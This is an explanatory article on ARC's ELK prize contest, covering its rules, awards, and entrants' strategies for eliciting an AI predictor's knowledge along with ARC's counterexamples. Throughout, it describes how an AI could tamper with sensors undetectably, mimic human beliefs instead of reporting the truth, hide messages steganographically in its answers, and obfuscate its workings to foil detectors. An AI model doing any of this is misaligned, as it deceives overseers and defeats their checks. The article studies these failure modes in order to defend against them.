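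In the Alignment Research Center's version of the proposal, an experiment fails if the AI has tampered with the instruments that record its result or the machinery that carries it out. People could try to prevent this by using the same sensors and actuators as the AI, which it then couldn't disable without crippling itself. But the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself by then. It could also hide the information it needs inside a harmless-looking video, or accept being crippled.

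An experiment can also introduce tampering and so produce alarming evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong. The builder might respond by flagging any state in which a short experiment gives an alarming result, since exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch. ARC's counterexample is an AI that makes its tampering slow to undo. If the AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, reversing the work and revealing the problem takes N steps.

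| State of the vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps to alarming evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 200 (by tampering from scratch) |
| Simple tampering (N = 10) | 200 | 10 |
| Thorough tampering (N = 300) | 3,100 | 300 |

A rule that flags every state less than 200 steps from alarming evidence catches the simple attempt but misses the thorough one, which looks safer than an untouched vault. ARC's illustration uses N = 100, which the rule would still catch. The rule fails once N reaches 200, after 2,100 steps of tampering.

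**Resemblance to visible tampering.** Before the tampering is complete, there may be a moment when something is clearly about to go wrong. Someone who wants to fake the footage has to specify what the camera will show. If that specification were slightly different, nearly the same plan would put something physically impossible on screen, and people would know that somebody had tampered with the camera. They could then reject the original plan because it resembles this one, without understanding how either works.

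One such proposal, from a commenter on the report, was to measure the distance between the AI's picture of a situation and a person's by how much their predictions differ, whatever actions follow. ARC objected that the AI could connect the camera and actuators to a box that simulates what a person expects, so the distance to a normal, safe vault would be zero. The commenter hoped that the steps leading to this state would still look suspicious.

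The Alignment Research Center defeats this hope with plans that fail if they're changed even slightly. In its extreme example, the AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the actions does. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 was supposed to make hidden tampering visible, but it makes the device shut the AI down before any tampering happens, so there's no visible version of the plan to compare with the hidden one.

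This is far-fetched, but a chaotic environment could have a similar effect. If changing the action at step 17 affects which actions are possible at step 140, the AI has to prepare for its tampering well in advance. Two plans that the AI considers similar may then look completely different to people.

### The contest's hard case

Many of these counterexamples use a general tactic that ARC calls "get what you train for". If the builder proposes training a model to minimize a loss L, the breaker imagines a model whose outputs make L as small as possible. For example, when people label scenes with the help of extra sensors, the model predicts what they will conclude from those sensors. When the builder rewards a reporter for working with few predictors, the reporter deliberately fails on all but one. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because regularization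 disfavours it, or why the strategy would work even if training did produce it.

ARC condensed the existing counterexamples into nine features of a possible world. In plain words, they are:

1. The predictor's concepts differ so much from people's that translating between them can be extremely complex.
2. The human net, even after people have learned all they can from their AI assistants, is far simpler than the predictor's.
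3. The predictor's net can be as large as the breaker likes, and each human concept depends on a fixed fraction of it, so translation can take any amount of computation.
4. The human simulator can cheaply answer any question people think of as well as the direct translator can. The builder may still find a trick for generating harder questions.
5. The predictor sometimes works out what people will believe before it works out the truth.
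6. The predictor's net, despite its size, has a very short description, shorter than that of the human net.
7. For some plans, the predictor foresees tampering while people see nothing suspicious.
8. After some tampering, no further action can reveal that anything is wrong.
9. Some undetectable tampering has no resemblance that people could recognise to detectable tampering, and its early steps can't lead to detectable tampering.

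A strategy has to work in a world with all nine, unless the builder can show that some of them are impossible or contradict each other. The second and sixth could both hold, even though one makes the predictor's net far more complex than the human net and the other gives it a shorter description. In the Game of Life, for example, a few rules govern any number of cells.

A real predictor also has to know how the world starts out, and Christiano and colleagues admit that this part of its description can't be short. It includes the people in the room, and so everything the predictor knows about human psychology. A builder might therefore argue that the sixth feature is impossible. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would rescue the penalty on working with many predictors, though they don't consider the question completely settled. Both reporters fully specify how people answer questions,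 so both save equally on the part of the description that concerns people, and the simulator is still simpler. The direct translator would have to make up the difference by saving more on the rest of the predictor's description.

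## The prize rules and what they paid for

ARC opened its contest in the first week of January 2022. To qualify, entrants didn't have to solve ELK, but they needed a training strategy that the breaker could defeat only by adding something new to the nine features of the hard case.

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and entered the contest, described one of its attractions in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). An entrant needed only one plausible move in a game that already had several worked examples, and the move was allowed to fail as the earlier ones had. Karnofsky also warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

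### What ARC asked for

Entrants filled in a template document and shared it with ARC, which could then publish their ideas under the entrants' names. Entrants could publish their ideas themselves once the contest ended or ARC had posted a counterexample.

ARC wanted strategies precise enough that it could see how to implement them. Someone with only a broad idea could submit it with either a new counterexample that ruled out the whole category or one specific version that ARC could understand precisely. Anyone proposing a regularizer was supposed to have in mind a concrete case with all nine features, and to confirm that the regularizer favoured the direct translator in that case. ARC set a higher bar for strategies based only on the reporter's behaviour.

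Comments under the announcement showed that, in practice, entrants had to leave the predictor's training alone. One reader suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in human concepts. The limit on extra resources ruled this out, since a predictor with alien concepts might predict better. Another reader asked why the limit didn't rule out every proposal, since they all push training away from a human simulator and towards a reporter that needs more resources. The reply was that the reporter should need far fewer resources to train than the predictor. If it needs 10% as many, doubling that brings the figure to only 20%, whereas restricting the predictor's concepts could make the whole system much less efficient.

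A strategy also had to work for almost any kind of neural network and for many different questions. One commenter thought these two requirements made the problem unsolvable and said they wouldn't attempt it unless ARC loosened them.

Someone else proposed starting with a weak evaluator, punishing the reporter severely whenever it deceived this evaluator, and repeating the process with slightly stronger evaluators until the reporter learned never to deceive. The reply used a thought experiment in which the designers draw possible reporters at random from a giant barrel, throw back any that make a mistake in training, and keep the first one that makes none. The proposal fails if that reporter could be a simulator of the best human evaluator. Gradient descent doesn't draw at random, but the builder had to show that it wouldn't find the simulator.

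### What each outcome paid

The announcement set out three levels of payment:

- **$5,000** for any proposal that cleared the bar, meaning that the breaker had to specify something new about the test case.
- **$50,000** for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break.
- **Sums in between** for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, and for proposals that came with a novel counterexample, clarified some other aspect of the problem, or were interesting in other ways.

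ARC set no limit on the number of $5,000 prizes, so entrants weren't directly competing with each other. An entrant could submit several proposals, and ARC promised to pay at least what the best one would have earned alone, though perhaps not much more. ARC kept the final say over every award and admitted that the rules weren't fully precise.

ARC paid for ideas it already had because it wanted to support people while they learned enough about the problem to start contributing. It also thought trying to solve ELK in the worst case was a good way for outsiders to "get into ARC's headspace", and it was looking for people to hire. But it hoped for new ideas too, since it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

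To help people learn the game, ARC invited questions, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and said it would try to answer them all. Entrants could also email a rough outline before writing a full proposal. ARC would try to tell them whether the outline qualified, might qualify with specific changes, was too hard to understand, or was unlikely to succeed. ARC warned that it might run out of time if too many people wrote in.

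The final results added a fourth level that wasn't in the announced schedule, a $1,000 honorable mention. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference between an honorable mention and a full prize with proposals that reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. The reporter can pass information to that AI through its choice of words, regardless of what its answers mean. ARC considered this kind of loophole essentially always available, so a proposal with this flaw earned at most an honorable mention. A proposal that closed the simple loopholes could win a prize, because the breaker then needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world to defeat it.

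It wasn't always clear whether a counterexample was new. For some proposals, ARC had a counterexample that was technically different from one in its report but had the same structure, and ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether these proposals deserved a prize. The decision was easier for most of them because they had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to break.

An entrant known only as P disputed one of these decisions after the results came out, arguing that none of the published counterexamples defeated a proposal of P's that had received an honorable mention. Several replies later, ARC realised that it had been looking at a different, very similar submission from P. It then sketched a new counterexample, but conceded that the sketch wasn't yet a formal description and that the proposal seemed somewhat harder to break than an earlier one of ARC's own. The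 exchange shows how much depended on ARC reading each entry correctly, though it doesn't show that the original award was wrong. ARC said that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and no doubt plenty of mistakes, which it didn't plan to correct because it lacked the time.

### A bar that rose during the contest

By the time the contest opened, ARC had given retroactive awards to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for earlier proposals. It had also made the prizes harder to win by adding the relevant counterexamples to the list that new entries had to handle.

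ARC could tighten the requirements again at any time. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might describe the idea in a comment, credit it, and post a counterexample. Every later entry then had to handle that counterexample too. Counterexamples that ARC didn't post had no effect on other people's entries.

The same proposal could therefore win $5,000 one week and fail to qualify the next. Entering early was safer, especially with an idea that other people were likely to have. Waiting also had some advantages, because later entrants could read more of ARC's answers and try to repair ideas it had already broken.

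The uncertain closing date made this choice harder. ARC at first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader complained that this made them much more hesitant to take part, because they wanted to spread the work over a couple of weeks around other commitments and worried that the contest would end before they had submitted anything. They might have made time for a firm deadline, even one the following Friday.

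ARC later settled on a deadline of 15 February. The official cut-off, given in the comments, was when the person receiving the entries checked their email on the 16th, usually at about 10 a.m. Pacific time.

Another entrant asked whether publishing a proposal on a blog before the deadline would make it ineligible. They thought publishing immediately would be better for research because others could discuss the idea, but that ARC might prefer them to wait. The moving bar also gave entrants their own reason to wait. A published idea could inspire similar entries, which could prompt ARC to post a counterexample before the original entrant had submitted a final version.

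### The awards

| Stage | Proposals | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive awards | Existing proposals from four people | $5,000 (Dalrymple), $3,000 (Kumar), $2,000 (Maxwell), $1,000 (Shavit) | $11,000 |
| First round, entries before 14 January | 30, from 25 people | $5,000 to $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Final count | 197 | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 | $274,000 |

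Sam Marks received the largest award in the first round, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and P received $10,000 each, Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was a board member. The Alignment Research Center announced eight winners but listed payments to only seven people, so it may have counted Karnofsky as the eighth.

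The final total of $274,000 almost certainly includes the $70,000 from the first round, because it covers the whole contest from January to February and most of the first-round winners appear again in the results post.

The retroactive awards were probably separate from the final total. Kumar's $3,000 and Maxwell's $2,000 must have been, because they are too small to be among the 32 prizes and too large to be honorable mentions. If the other two retroactive awards were also separate, ARC spent $285,000 altogether.

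The honorable mentions account for $24,000 of the final total, which leaves $250,000 for the prizes:

$250,000 / 32 = $7,812.50

The average prize was therefore much closer to the $5,000 minimum than to the advertised maximum of $50,000, and no award came near that maximum. The 32 prizes totaled $90,000 more than they would have if each had been $5,000, and Marks's award accounted for $15,000 of the difference. If all the prizes were multiples of $5,000, as in the first round, the remaining $75,000 could have raised at most fifteen others above the minimum, so at least half of the prizes were exactly $5,000.

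The lack of larger awards fits with what ARC found in the entries. Some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their number and quality surprised it. But the entries were more similar than ARC had expected, and most explored approaches it had also considered, which would have disqualified them from the top prize however good they were.

About 16% of the 197 proposals won a prize. The rate seems to have fallen during the contest, from 23% of the first 30 proposals to 15% of the remaining 167, if each of the seven payments in the first round counts as one prize. The average prize also fell, from $10,000 to $7,200. The rising bar may explain some of this, but the later entries may also have been weaker, and ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves.

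Christiano had earlier helped run a smaller contest, the AI Alignment Prize, with Mowshowitz and Slepnev. In *From Announcement*, the three reported over 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* shows entries falling from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, with 17 winners in total. It puts the total paid at $50,000, though its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000. The ELK contest paid at least four times either amount and attracted about twice as many entries in roughly six weeks.

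A participant in a discussion of the earlier prize concluded that rewarding the best work wasn't a good way to attract beginners, who needed gradual rewards rather than a few large ones. ARC came closer to gradual rewards in its contest by paying a fixed minimum to everyone who met its standard and $1,000 to some who narrowly missed it.

### What the rules rewarded

An entry could win the minimum prize of $5,000 without telling ARC anything new, as long as none of the published counterexamples defeated it. The obvious way to win that prize was to study the latest counterexample and find a way around it. A completely different approach might win ten times as much, but entrants couldn't know whether ARC had already considered it in private.

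The $5,000 rule also did not depend on how likely a strategy was to work. Suppose one strategy would work in almost every realistic case but fails in the hard case on ARC's list, while another works in the hard case but would fail in most realistic ones for a reason nobody has listed. Only the second qualifies under this rule, even though designers would be better off using the first. A strategy like the second is still hard to find, because it has to cope with all nine features at once.

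When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described its counterexamples to the earlier outside proposals, it thought that estimating the probability of the most likely failures would also be interesting, but said it was "definitely not" doing that. ARC may have informally considered probability when it judged how promising an idea was for the larger awards.

One commenter asked whether the bad reporter would still count as a counterexample if a builder could prove that the chance of training producing it shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. In that case, people could train models until the end of the universe without ever seeing one. Under a literal reading of the worst-case standard, it would still count, although ARC could have used its discretion to reward the proof anyway.

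## What entrants proposed and what broke it

Most entrants had similar ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grouped the 197 proposals by the counterexamples that broke them, and about 90% fell into its main groups. ARC had expected less overlap, and it already knew most of the approaches.

The winning entries were even more concentrated. More than half of the 29 that ARC listed by family tried to make the reporter useful to a second AI.

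| Strategy | Winning entries listed |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to a second AI | 16 |
| Penalize the reporter for depending on many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | 1 |

The counts are approximate because ARC sometimes listed a person with several good entries only once. They also include two entries from Karnofsky, who couldn't accept prize money.

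Some of this convergence was predictable, because the entrants had all started from the same report. ARC had also told them that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and that they should look for a loss term that depends on the model's structure. So the similarity of the entries is only weak evidence that few other approaches exist.

Most of the counterexamples rely on the contest's hard-case assumption that the human simulator can be simpler and faster than the direct translator by as wide a margin as the breaker likes. When the builder adds a new test, the breaker modifies the simulator to pass it. This makes the simulator more complex or slower, but it is still simpler and faster than the translator, so training selects it.

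### Answers that vary with the world

Only the direct translator gives different answers in worlds that look identical on camera, so some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Training could measure that variation by how hard the answers are to predict, or by how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's reporter gets a high score by answering at random. It predicts what a person would believe from the footage, then describes one possible world drawn according to that person's probabilities, rather than the most likely one. If a person watching a video would put the chance that the diamond was stolen at 20%, the reporter answers "gone" for about a fifth of the internal states that lead to that video and "safe" for the rest.

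This reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines which answer it draws. Its answers are very sensitive to that state but have nothing to do with where the diamond is. The training questions don't reveal this, because people are confident of the answers, which leaves almost nothing to draw at random.

ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals in the family received honorable mentions and no prizes.

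### A reporter that helps a second AI

Random answers vary a lot but don't seem very useful, so the next idea is to reward useful information. In the largest family of winning entries, a second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, and the reporter scores well if the answers help.

Most often, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. In other versions, it had to predict future observations or do something physical, such as tampering with the sensors or defending them. It could get only a few answers from the reporter or keep asking questions until it had an essentially complete picture of the world in human terms.

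This seems to deal with the random-seed reporter, as long as the second AI has limited computing power. The predictor's state determined the random draw, so the drawn world contains information about that state, but recovering it may take far too much computation. An honest description is easy to use.

The breaker's first reply is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter can word the same answer in many ways. If it has 1,024 ways to phrase "yes, the diamond is on the pedestal", its choice of wording can carry up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, whereas a plain yes or no carries at most one.

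It can also exploit questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the true answer to each has an independent 90% chance of being "yes". Each true answer then carries

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so an honest reporter conveys about 47 bits in total. A reporter that ignores the truth and treats each answer as a digit in a code can convey 100. People can't mark any of these answers wrong, and the second AI can easily learn the code. Honesty conveys as much only if the true answers are as unpredictable as coin flips.

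ARC treated such channels as always available, so a proposal that left them open earned at most $1,000.

Many entrants tried to close these channels. They limited the reporter's choice of wording, either by stripping its answers down to their meaning or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter that claims a robber came in through the roof, for example, can't also claim that the roof is intact. This stops the reporter from making up each uncertain answer separately, and finding a consistent set of answers that also carries the message might take an enormous amount of computation.

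To get around both repairs, the reporter has to choose a whole world that a person would find plausible given the footage, and encode its message in that choice. ARC didn't know whether a reporter could do this efficiently in general, so it described cases in which the reporter could. In the simplest case, some details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have no connection with anything else people ask about. The reporter can make these up without contradicting itself.

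The builder can ban questions that obviously have nothing to do with the vault, but the footage may leave relevant details just as unconstrained. If someone could have tampered with the camera, the footage leaves much open about what is in the room. The footage also doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it, so the reporter may answer that question in whatever way best encodes its message.

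Proposals that forced the breaker to assume such convenient hiding places won prizes. If two entrants had the same basic idea, the one who had blocked the simple codes would receive at least $4,000 more.

One entrant who won $10,000 for a proposal in this family thought it also survived the harder counterexample. They hadn't found a convincing replacement for it, but they also weren't sure the method was promising in practice.

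The proposal that P defended after the results came out reverses the direction of the task. P wanted to train a model to generate the predictor's activations z from a question Q and its answer A, then use it to answer new questions by Bayes' rule:

Pr(A | Q, z) ∝ Pr(A | Q) × Pr(z | Q, A)

The preferred answer is then roughly the one that makes the predictor's actual state most likely. Training doesn't reward the model for encoding extra information in the answers, because people supply the answers and the model is trained only to match the distribution of activations.

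P expected a penalty on computation to favour honesty here, because an honest model can turn the word "diamond" directly into a representation of a diamond, while a bad one first has to work out every situation where a person would say "diamond". ARC agreed that this looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. ARC's tentative counterexample resembled the one against penalizing downstream variables. P replied that people are always right in the training data, so a model would gain neither speed nor accuracy there by working out what they might wrongly believe.

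### Continuity

Sam Marks's entry, which won the largest award of the first round, considers small changes in the world. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each later one. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen takes about 2 milliseconds and goes up entirely between two frames, so the footage looks normal.

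The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. The human simulator's answer changes from a missing diamond in the first nine attempts to a safe one in the tenth. Even if the camera's picture depends smoothly on what happens in the room, the simulator has to infer what happened from the picture, and the inverse of a continuous function can have jumps.

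Christiano and colleagues had already suggested that people could look for something similar by hand. They might find two worlds with nearly identical actions and footage, and a reporter that describes tampering only in the one where it is obvious. Marks's approach would let training find such pairs automatically, using distances inside the predictor. A simple version of the penalty is

R(r) = average of |r(z) − r(z′)| over pairs of states with |z − z′| < ε

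where z and z′ are internal states of the predictor, r(z) is the reporter's answer, and ε is a small number. The questions should be ones whose answers people expect to change gradually, such as where an object is or which way it is facing.

This works only if a small change in the predictor's state corresponds to a small change in the world. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text, but it can change the description from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator's answer must then change sharply, so the penalty may well favour the human simulator.

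The builder might respond by training the predictor to use a smoother representation, such as one in which the world's future varies continuously with its current state. It isn't clear that a smooth representation exists in general. Even if it does, the properties that training would use to enforce smoothness can themselves be discontinuous. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found any definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

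ARC already knew the basic intuition. Taylor and colleagues had proposed learning a measure of distance between possible worlds, under which worlds change slowly over time and nearby worlds behave alike. Christiano and colleagues sympathised with that idea but hadn't managed to turn it into a promising approach. Marks could still win because none of the nine features in the hard case describes a predictor whose states change abruptly.

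### Restricting what the reporter can read

Like the downstream penalty, several proposals tried to exploit the fact that the two reporters need to read different parts of the predictor:

- Penalize the reporter for each activation it reads.
- Train a "reconstructor" to predict the footage from the activations the reporter has read, and penalize the reporter if it succeeds.
- Force the reporter to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor.
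- Show many reporters different random parts of the predictor and hope that some of them answer honestly.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read as it goes, the counterexample to the downstream penalty applies almost unchanged, because finding out what people will believe may require reading fewer activations than finding out the truth.

The designers could instead choose in advance a small set of activations for the reporter to read for each question. But a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, with each claim's position depending on the order in which the predictor detected things. An honest reporter that could read only a few fixed positions could not then answer most questions.

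Random selection fails if the translator needs far more activations than the simulator. Suppose the translator needs a billion activations, the simulator needs a thousand others, and training drops each activation independently. For a reasonable chance of keeping the whole billion, the probability of dropping each one can be no more than about one in a billion. At that rate, only about one selection in a million omits any of the simulator's thousand, so almost every reporter that has enough information to translate also has enough to simulate a person.

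Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. Another model would turn the state into a short summary from which the reporter could answer a large set of questions but couldn't reconstruct the footage. They hoped that if the reporter couldn't tell in detail what people would believe, it would do best by answering honestly.

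In ARC's counterexample, the compressor itself simulates a person. It works out how likely the person would consider each combination of answers, then uses the most efficient code, which gives likelier combinations shorter codes. The summary contains only the answers, so it reveals nothing else about the footage. But the answers include all the human simulator's mistakes. The summary is also shorter than one that would help with direct translation, because it omits everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

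This compressor may be too slow to run in practice. A set of 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of answers, and the simplest method has to go through them all. Some settings have shortcuts that come close to the best code, but the breaker has to assume that one is available. ARC counted this as a further pessimistic assumption. It agreed that compression does seem to make the bad reporter's job harder, and it expected the best compressor in practice to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others.

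### Interventions, sequences and helpers

Abram Demski, who also wrote about the builder-breaker game, proposed using the reporter to run "what if" experiments on the predictor:

1. Someone asks what would have happened if the answer to question Q had been A.
2. Training finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer A.
3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed part.
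4. The reporter answers more questions, and people judge whether its answers are plausible.

If the robber had never come in, for instance, the diamond should still be on the pedestal.

The method works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables in the predictor, which isn't true of a predictor that keeps its knowledge in an unpredictable list. The breaker can then describe a reporter that monitors one part of the computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the robber never came in", and simulates a person who accepts it.

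Altering the signal is a much smaller change than realistically rewriting the predictor's picture of the world, so training will produce the smaller one. The reporter's answers will then all look plausible, because it has learned what a person would find plausible.

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training a series of increasingly complex predictors M₁, …, M_N with matching reporters R₁, …, R_N. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, so the first reporter may be honest. Training would then penalize the difference between each reporter and the next. If consecutive predictors are similar enough, adjusting an honest reporter should add less complexity than replacing it with a human simulator, which always adds at least some fixed amount.

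ARC connected this to a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest because that takes only small updates. Its counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, fundamentally different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one way is to track individual cells and another is to track moving objects called gliders. The predictor can still change gradually, by averaging the two:

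prediction = (1 − w) × old method + w × new method

The weight w can increase smoothly from zero, but as soon as it is positive, a fully honest reporter needs an entire second translator for the new method. If that translator is more complex than a human simulator, training will add the simulator instead. The reporter might then be honest about knowledge that the predictor represents in one way and dishonest about the rest.

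A builder could hope that the predictor has an internal translator between the two methods, as it might if it used gliders to model most of the grid and cells to model important regions. ARC thought the breaker could easily assume it has none, because the predictor may do better by improving the new method until it replaces the old one.

In another strategy, the predictor passes some of its work to a helper AI that reasons in human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into those concepts, the helper draws conclusions from them, and the reporter translates the conclusions back. This might save the predictor some computation if the reporter is a direct translator. A human simulator gains nothing from the helper, because the simulator has already done the same reasoning to produce its description.

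The breaker's reporter gets useful work out of the helper without being honest. If the predictor needs the result of some calculation, the reporter can describe an imaginary room where a computer is running that calculation and its output is important to what happens next. The helper then spends its time on the calculation, and its picture of the world has almost no connection with the vault.

### Better judges, simulated worlds and many reporters

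Some entrants proposed something similar to the commenter's idea of training against stronger and stronger evaluators. They used a series of increasingly careful human judges, H(1), H(2), …, H(N), and hoped the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The objection, also similar, was that training may produce a simulator of some later judge H(M), who still misses some kinds of tampering.

The builder can label each training example with the number of its judge, so that a reporter also has to reproduce the early judges' mistakes. A reporter that simulates only H(M) would then do badly. But a reporter that has learned how the numbered examples arise could behave badly when given a number larger than N, which no real example had. It may even treat the number as an accident.

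Training in simulated worlds would let designers label everything correctly. They would need a wide range of simulations that closely resemble the real world, or their predictors would be worse than ones trained on real data. If they trained on both simulated and real data, the reporter might be honest only in the simulations. Using AI to build better simulators doesn't solve the problem, because the designers would then have to elicit the simulators' latent knowledge.

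Entrants proposed hiding random parts of the footage to make the human simulator's job harder, but a modified simulator can use its best guess at what is missing. Another proposal, rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video, may favour dishonesty. The human simulator already has access to what the video will show, and it describes a world that works as people expect, so a person who reasons normally from that description will predict well.

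Other entrants wanted to train many reporters and keep the ones that agreed with each other. This can help only if some reporters are already honest, and selecting for agreement may favour human simulators even more than direct translators. One entrant instead looked for outliers, testing many reporters on random inputs and expecting the honest ones to form a small, unusual group. ARC replied that there are exponentially many ways to modify the human simulator's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, each more likely to arise than the direct translator, so the honest group would be one of a huge number of small groups.

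### Recognising a human simulator

ARC would have accepted a method in which people inspected two finished reporters and picked out the direct translator, but entrants had to explain how people would tell which one it was. Some entrants proposed looking for a model of human reasoning inside the reporter. They suggested training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measuring how much they would have to alter the reporter before it predicted people well. They also considered comparing the reporter's structure with that of a known model of people.

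Both reporters answer the training questions correctly, so a test like this needs to define predicting people as something other than that. It could use cases where people are unsure of the answer, or ask for people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

In the comments on ARC's announcement, an entrant who hadn't won a prize described a variant based on computing time. They would first deliberately train a human simulator, penalizing it for admitting that the diamond was gone whenever people would have believed a lie. They would then penalize the real reporter for using about as much computation as the simulator. A bad reporter could escape this penalty by doing pointless extra computation.

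The Alignment Research Center's general counterexample is a human simulator with deliberately scrambled workings. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the detector would find nothing useful in either reporter and couldn't tell them apart. In the extreme case, cryptographic techniques known as indistinguishability obfuscation might let a reporter answer questions while preventing anyone from adapting its code for another purpose. ARC said that simpler scrambling would defeat each concrete proposal it had received.

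Two entrants extended the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors to include reporters that someone could easily modify to do so. Scrambling defeats this too, and all the proposals in this family received only honorable mentions.

One reader of the results objected that strong obfuscation takes enormous amounts of computing time and storage. In one implementation from 2017, an obfuscated program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes to produce and filled 11.6 gigabytes. By the same reader's figures, an obfuscated version of a standard encryption function would have taken about 272 years to run. ARC replied that the overhead is a constant factor for a given level of security, while the breaker can make the gap between simulator and translator as large as necessary.

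The reader accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules but still expected the detector to succeed in practice, because the later parts of a network have to process its activations and another network should be able to learn to do the same. ARC agreed that gradient descent could probably learn to use a scrambled reporter's activations. But these proposals work only if it is also simpler to get from the scrambled simulator back to the ordinary one than from the direct translator to a human simulator.

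## How credit was divided between builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders for building and did most of the breaking itself. Each winning entry required a new counterexample, which ARC usually found. ARC divided the credit the same way when it published the results, arranging its post by counterexample but listing entrants only under strategies. For instance, Sam Marks is listed under the continuity penalty, but nobody is listed under the counterexample in which the predictor describes the world in sentences. ARC didn't name the people behind the 24 honorable mentions.

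Under the announced awards, entrants could earn money for a counterexample only if they submitted it with a proposal, so showing why another person's strategy failed was not enough. The closest thing to a breaker's entry was a broad idea submitted with a new counterexample that ruled out every strategy of that kind.

### Outsiders who broke something

The clearest case came just before the contest, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credited Rohin Shah with both a proposal and a counterexample to it. Shah had privately suggested that ARC train a model to predict the readings of hypothetical sensors, and had sent the counterexample with the idea. ARC credited him in its post on outside proposals, which the forum LessWrong dates to 31 December 2021 in *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, its index of posts about the organization. ARC described two counterexamples to the strategy without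 specifying which was Shah's.

Days later, ARC announced its retroactive awards. The other three people whose proposals it had discussed in that post received between $2,000 and $5,000 each, but Shah wasn't on the list. ARC didn't say why, so it's unclear whether supplying the counterexample was the reason.

Several people acted as breakers in the comments under the contest announcement. One of them improved ARC's counterexample to penalizing downstream variables. The commenter understood the original to work only if the training data includes some tampering, so a builder might escape it by keeping the data clean, which would be much easier than solving the whole problem. The commenter's version works even when nobody has tampered with the training data.

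Another commenter suggested that imitative generalization could break even without an ontology mismatch. Training a model to match human inference may be harder than training it to predict on its own, in which case the strategy would be impractical. A third questioned a footnote in ARC's report, which claimed that the human simulator would always imply a stronger negative correlation between tampering and a real rescue than the direct translator does. The commenter pointed out that the simulator's correlation depends only on people's prior beliefs and on how likely the diamond is to look safe, not on how the two events are related in the predictor, so ARC couldn't be sure which reporter's correlation would be stronger.

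Two other commenters attempted much broader breaks. One distinguished facts that some humanly possible sensor could verify from facts that none could, and argued that part of ELK is impossible. The other posted three days after the deadline and thanked the entrant known as P. This commenter argued that, in the worst case, many mappings from the predictor's state to the answers fit the data perfectly, and people can't have a prior belief about which is right because they can't interpret the state. The commenter thought this defeated whole types of proposal, including every dataset made up only of actions, predictions, internal states and the desired answers.

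Every award ARC announced went to a proposal, so as far as the published lists show, these comments earned nothing. The rules also gave entrants little reason to attack each other's ideas in public. Defeating someone else's entry didn't improve their own chances, and if ARC adopted the counterexample, their own entries would have to handle it too.

Entrants had more reason to defend their ideas against ARC. One who had just received a retroactive award wrote a long reply to the counterexample about tiny machines that fake whatever people check. They argued that some possible sensor would detect the machines before all of them were active, and challenged ARC to describe a harm that no small set of futuristic sensors could reveal.

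Some entrants also sent ARC new counterexamples privately and may have earned larger awards for doing so. ARC didn't describe these counterexamples separately or name the people who found them. It published individual amounts for the retroactive awards and the first round, but not for the later winners, and it listed every first-round payment as being for a proposal.

ARC chose not to publish all the submissions and encouraged entrants to post their own. Its summaries leave out about 20 proposals. Unless entrants published their submissions, nobody outside ARC can trace the new counterexamples to their authors.

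### ARC as breaker and judge

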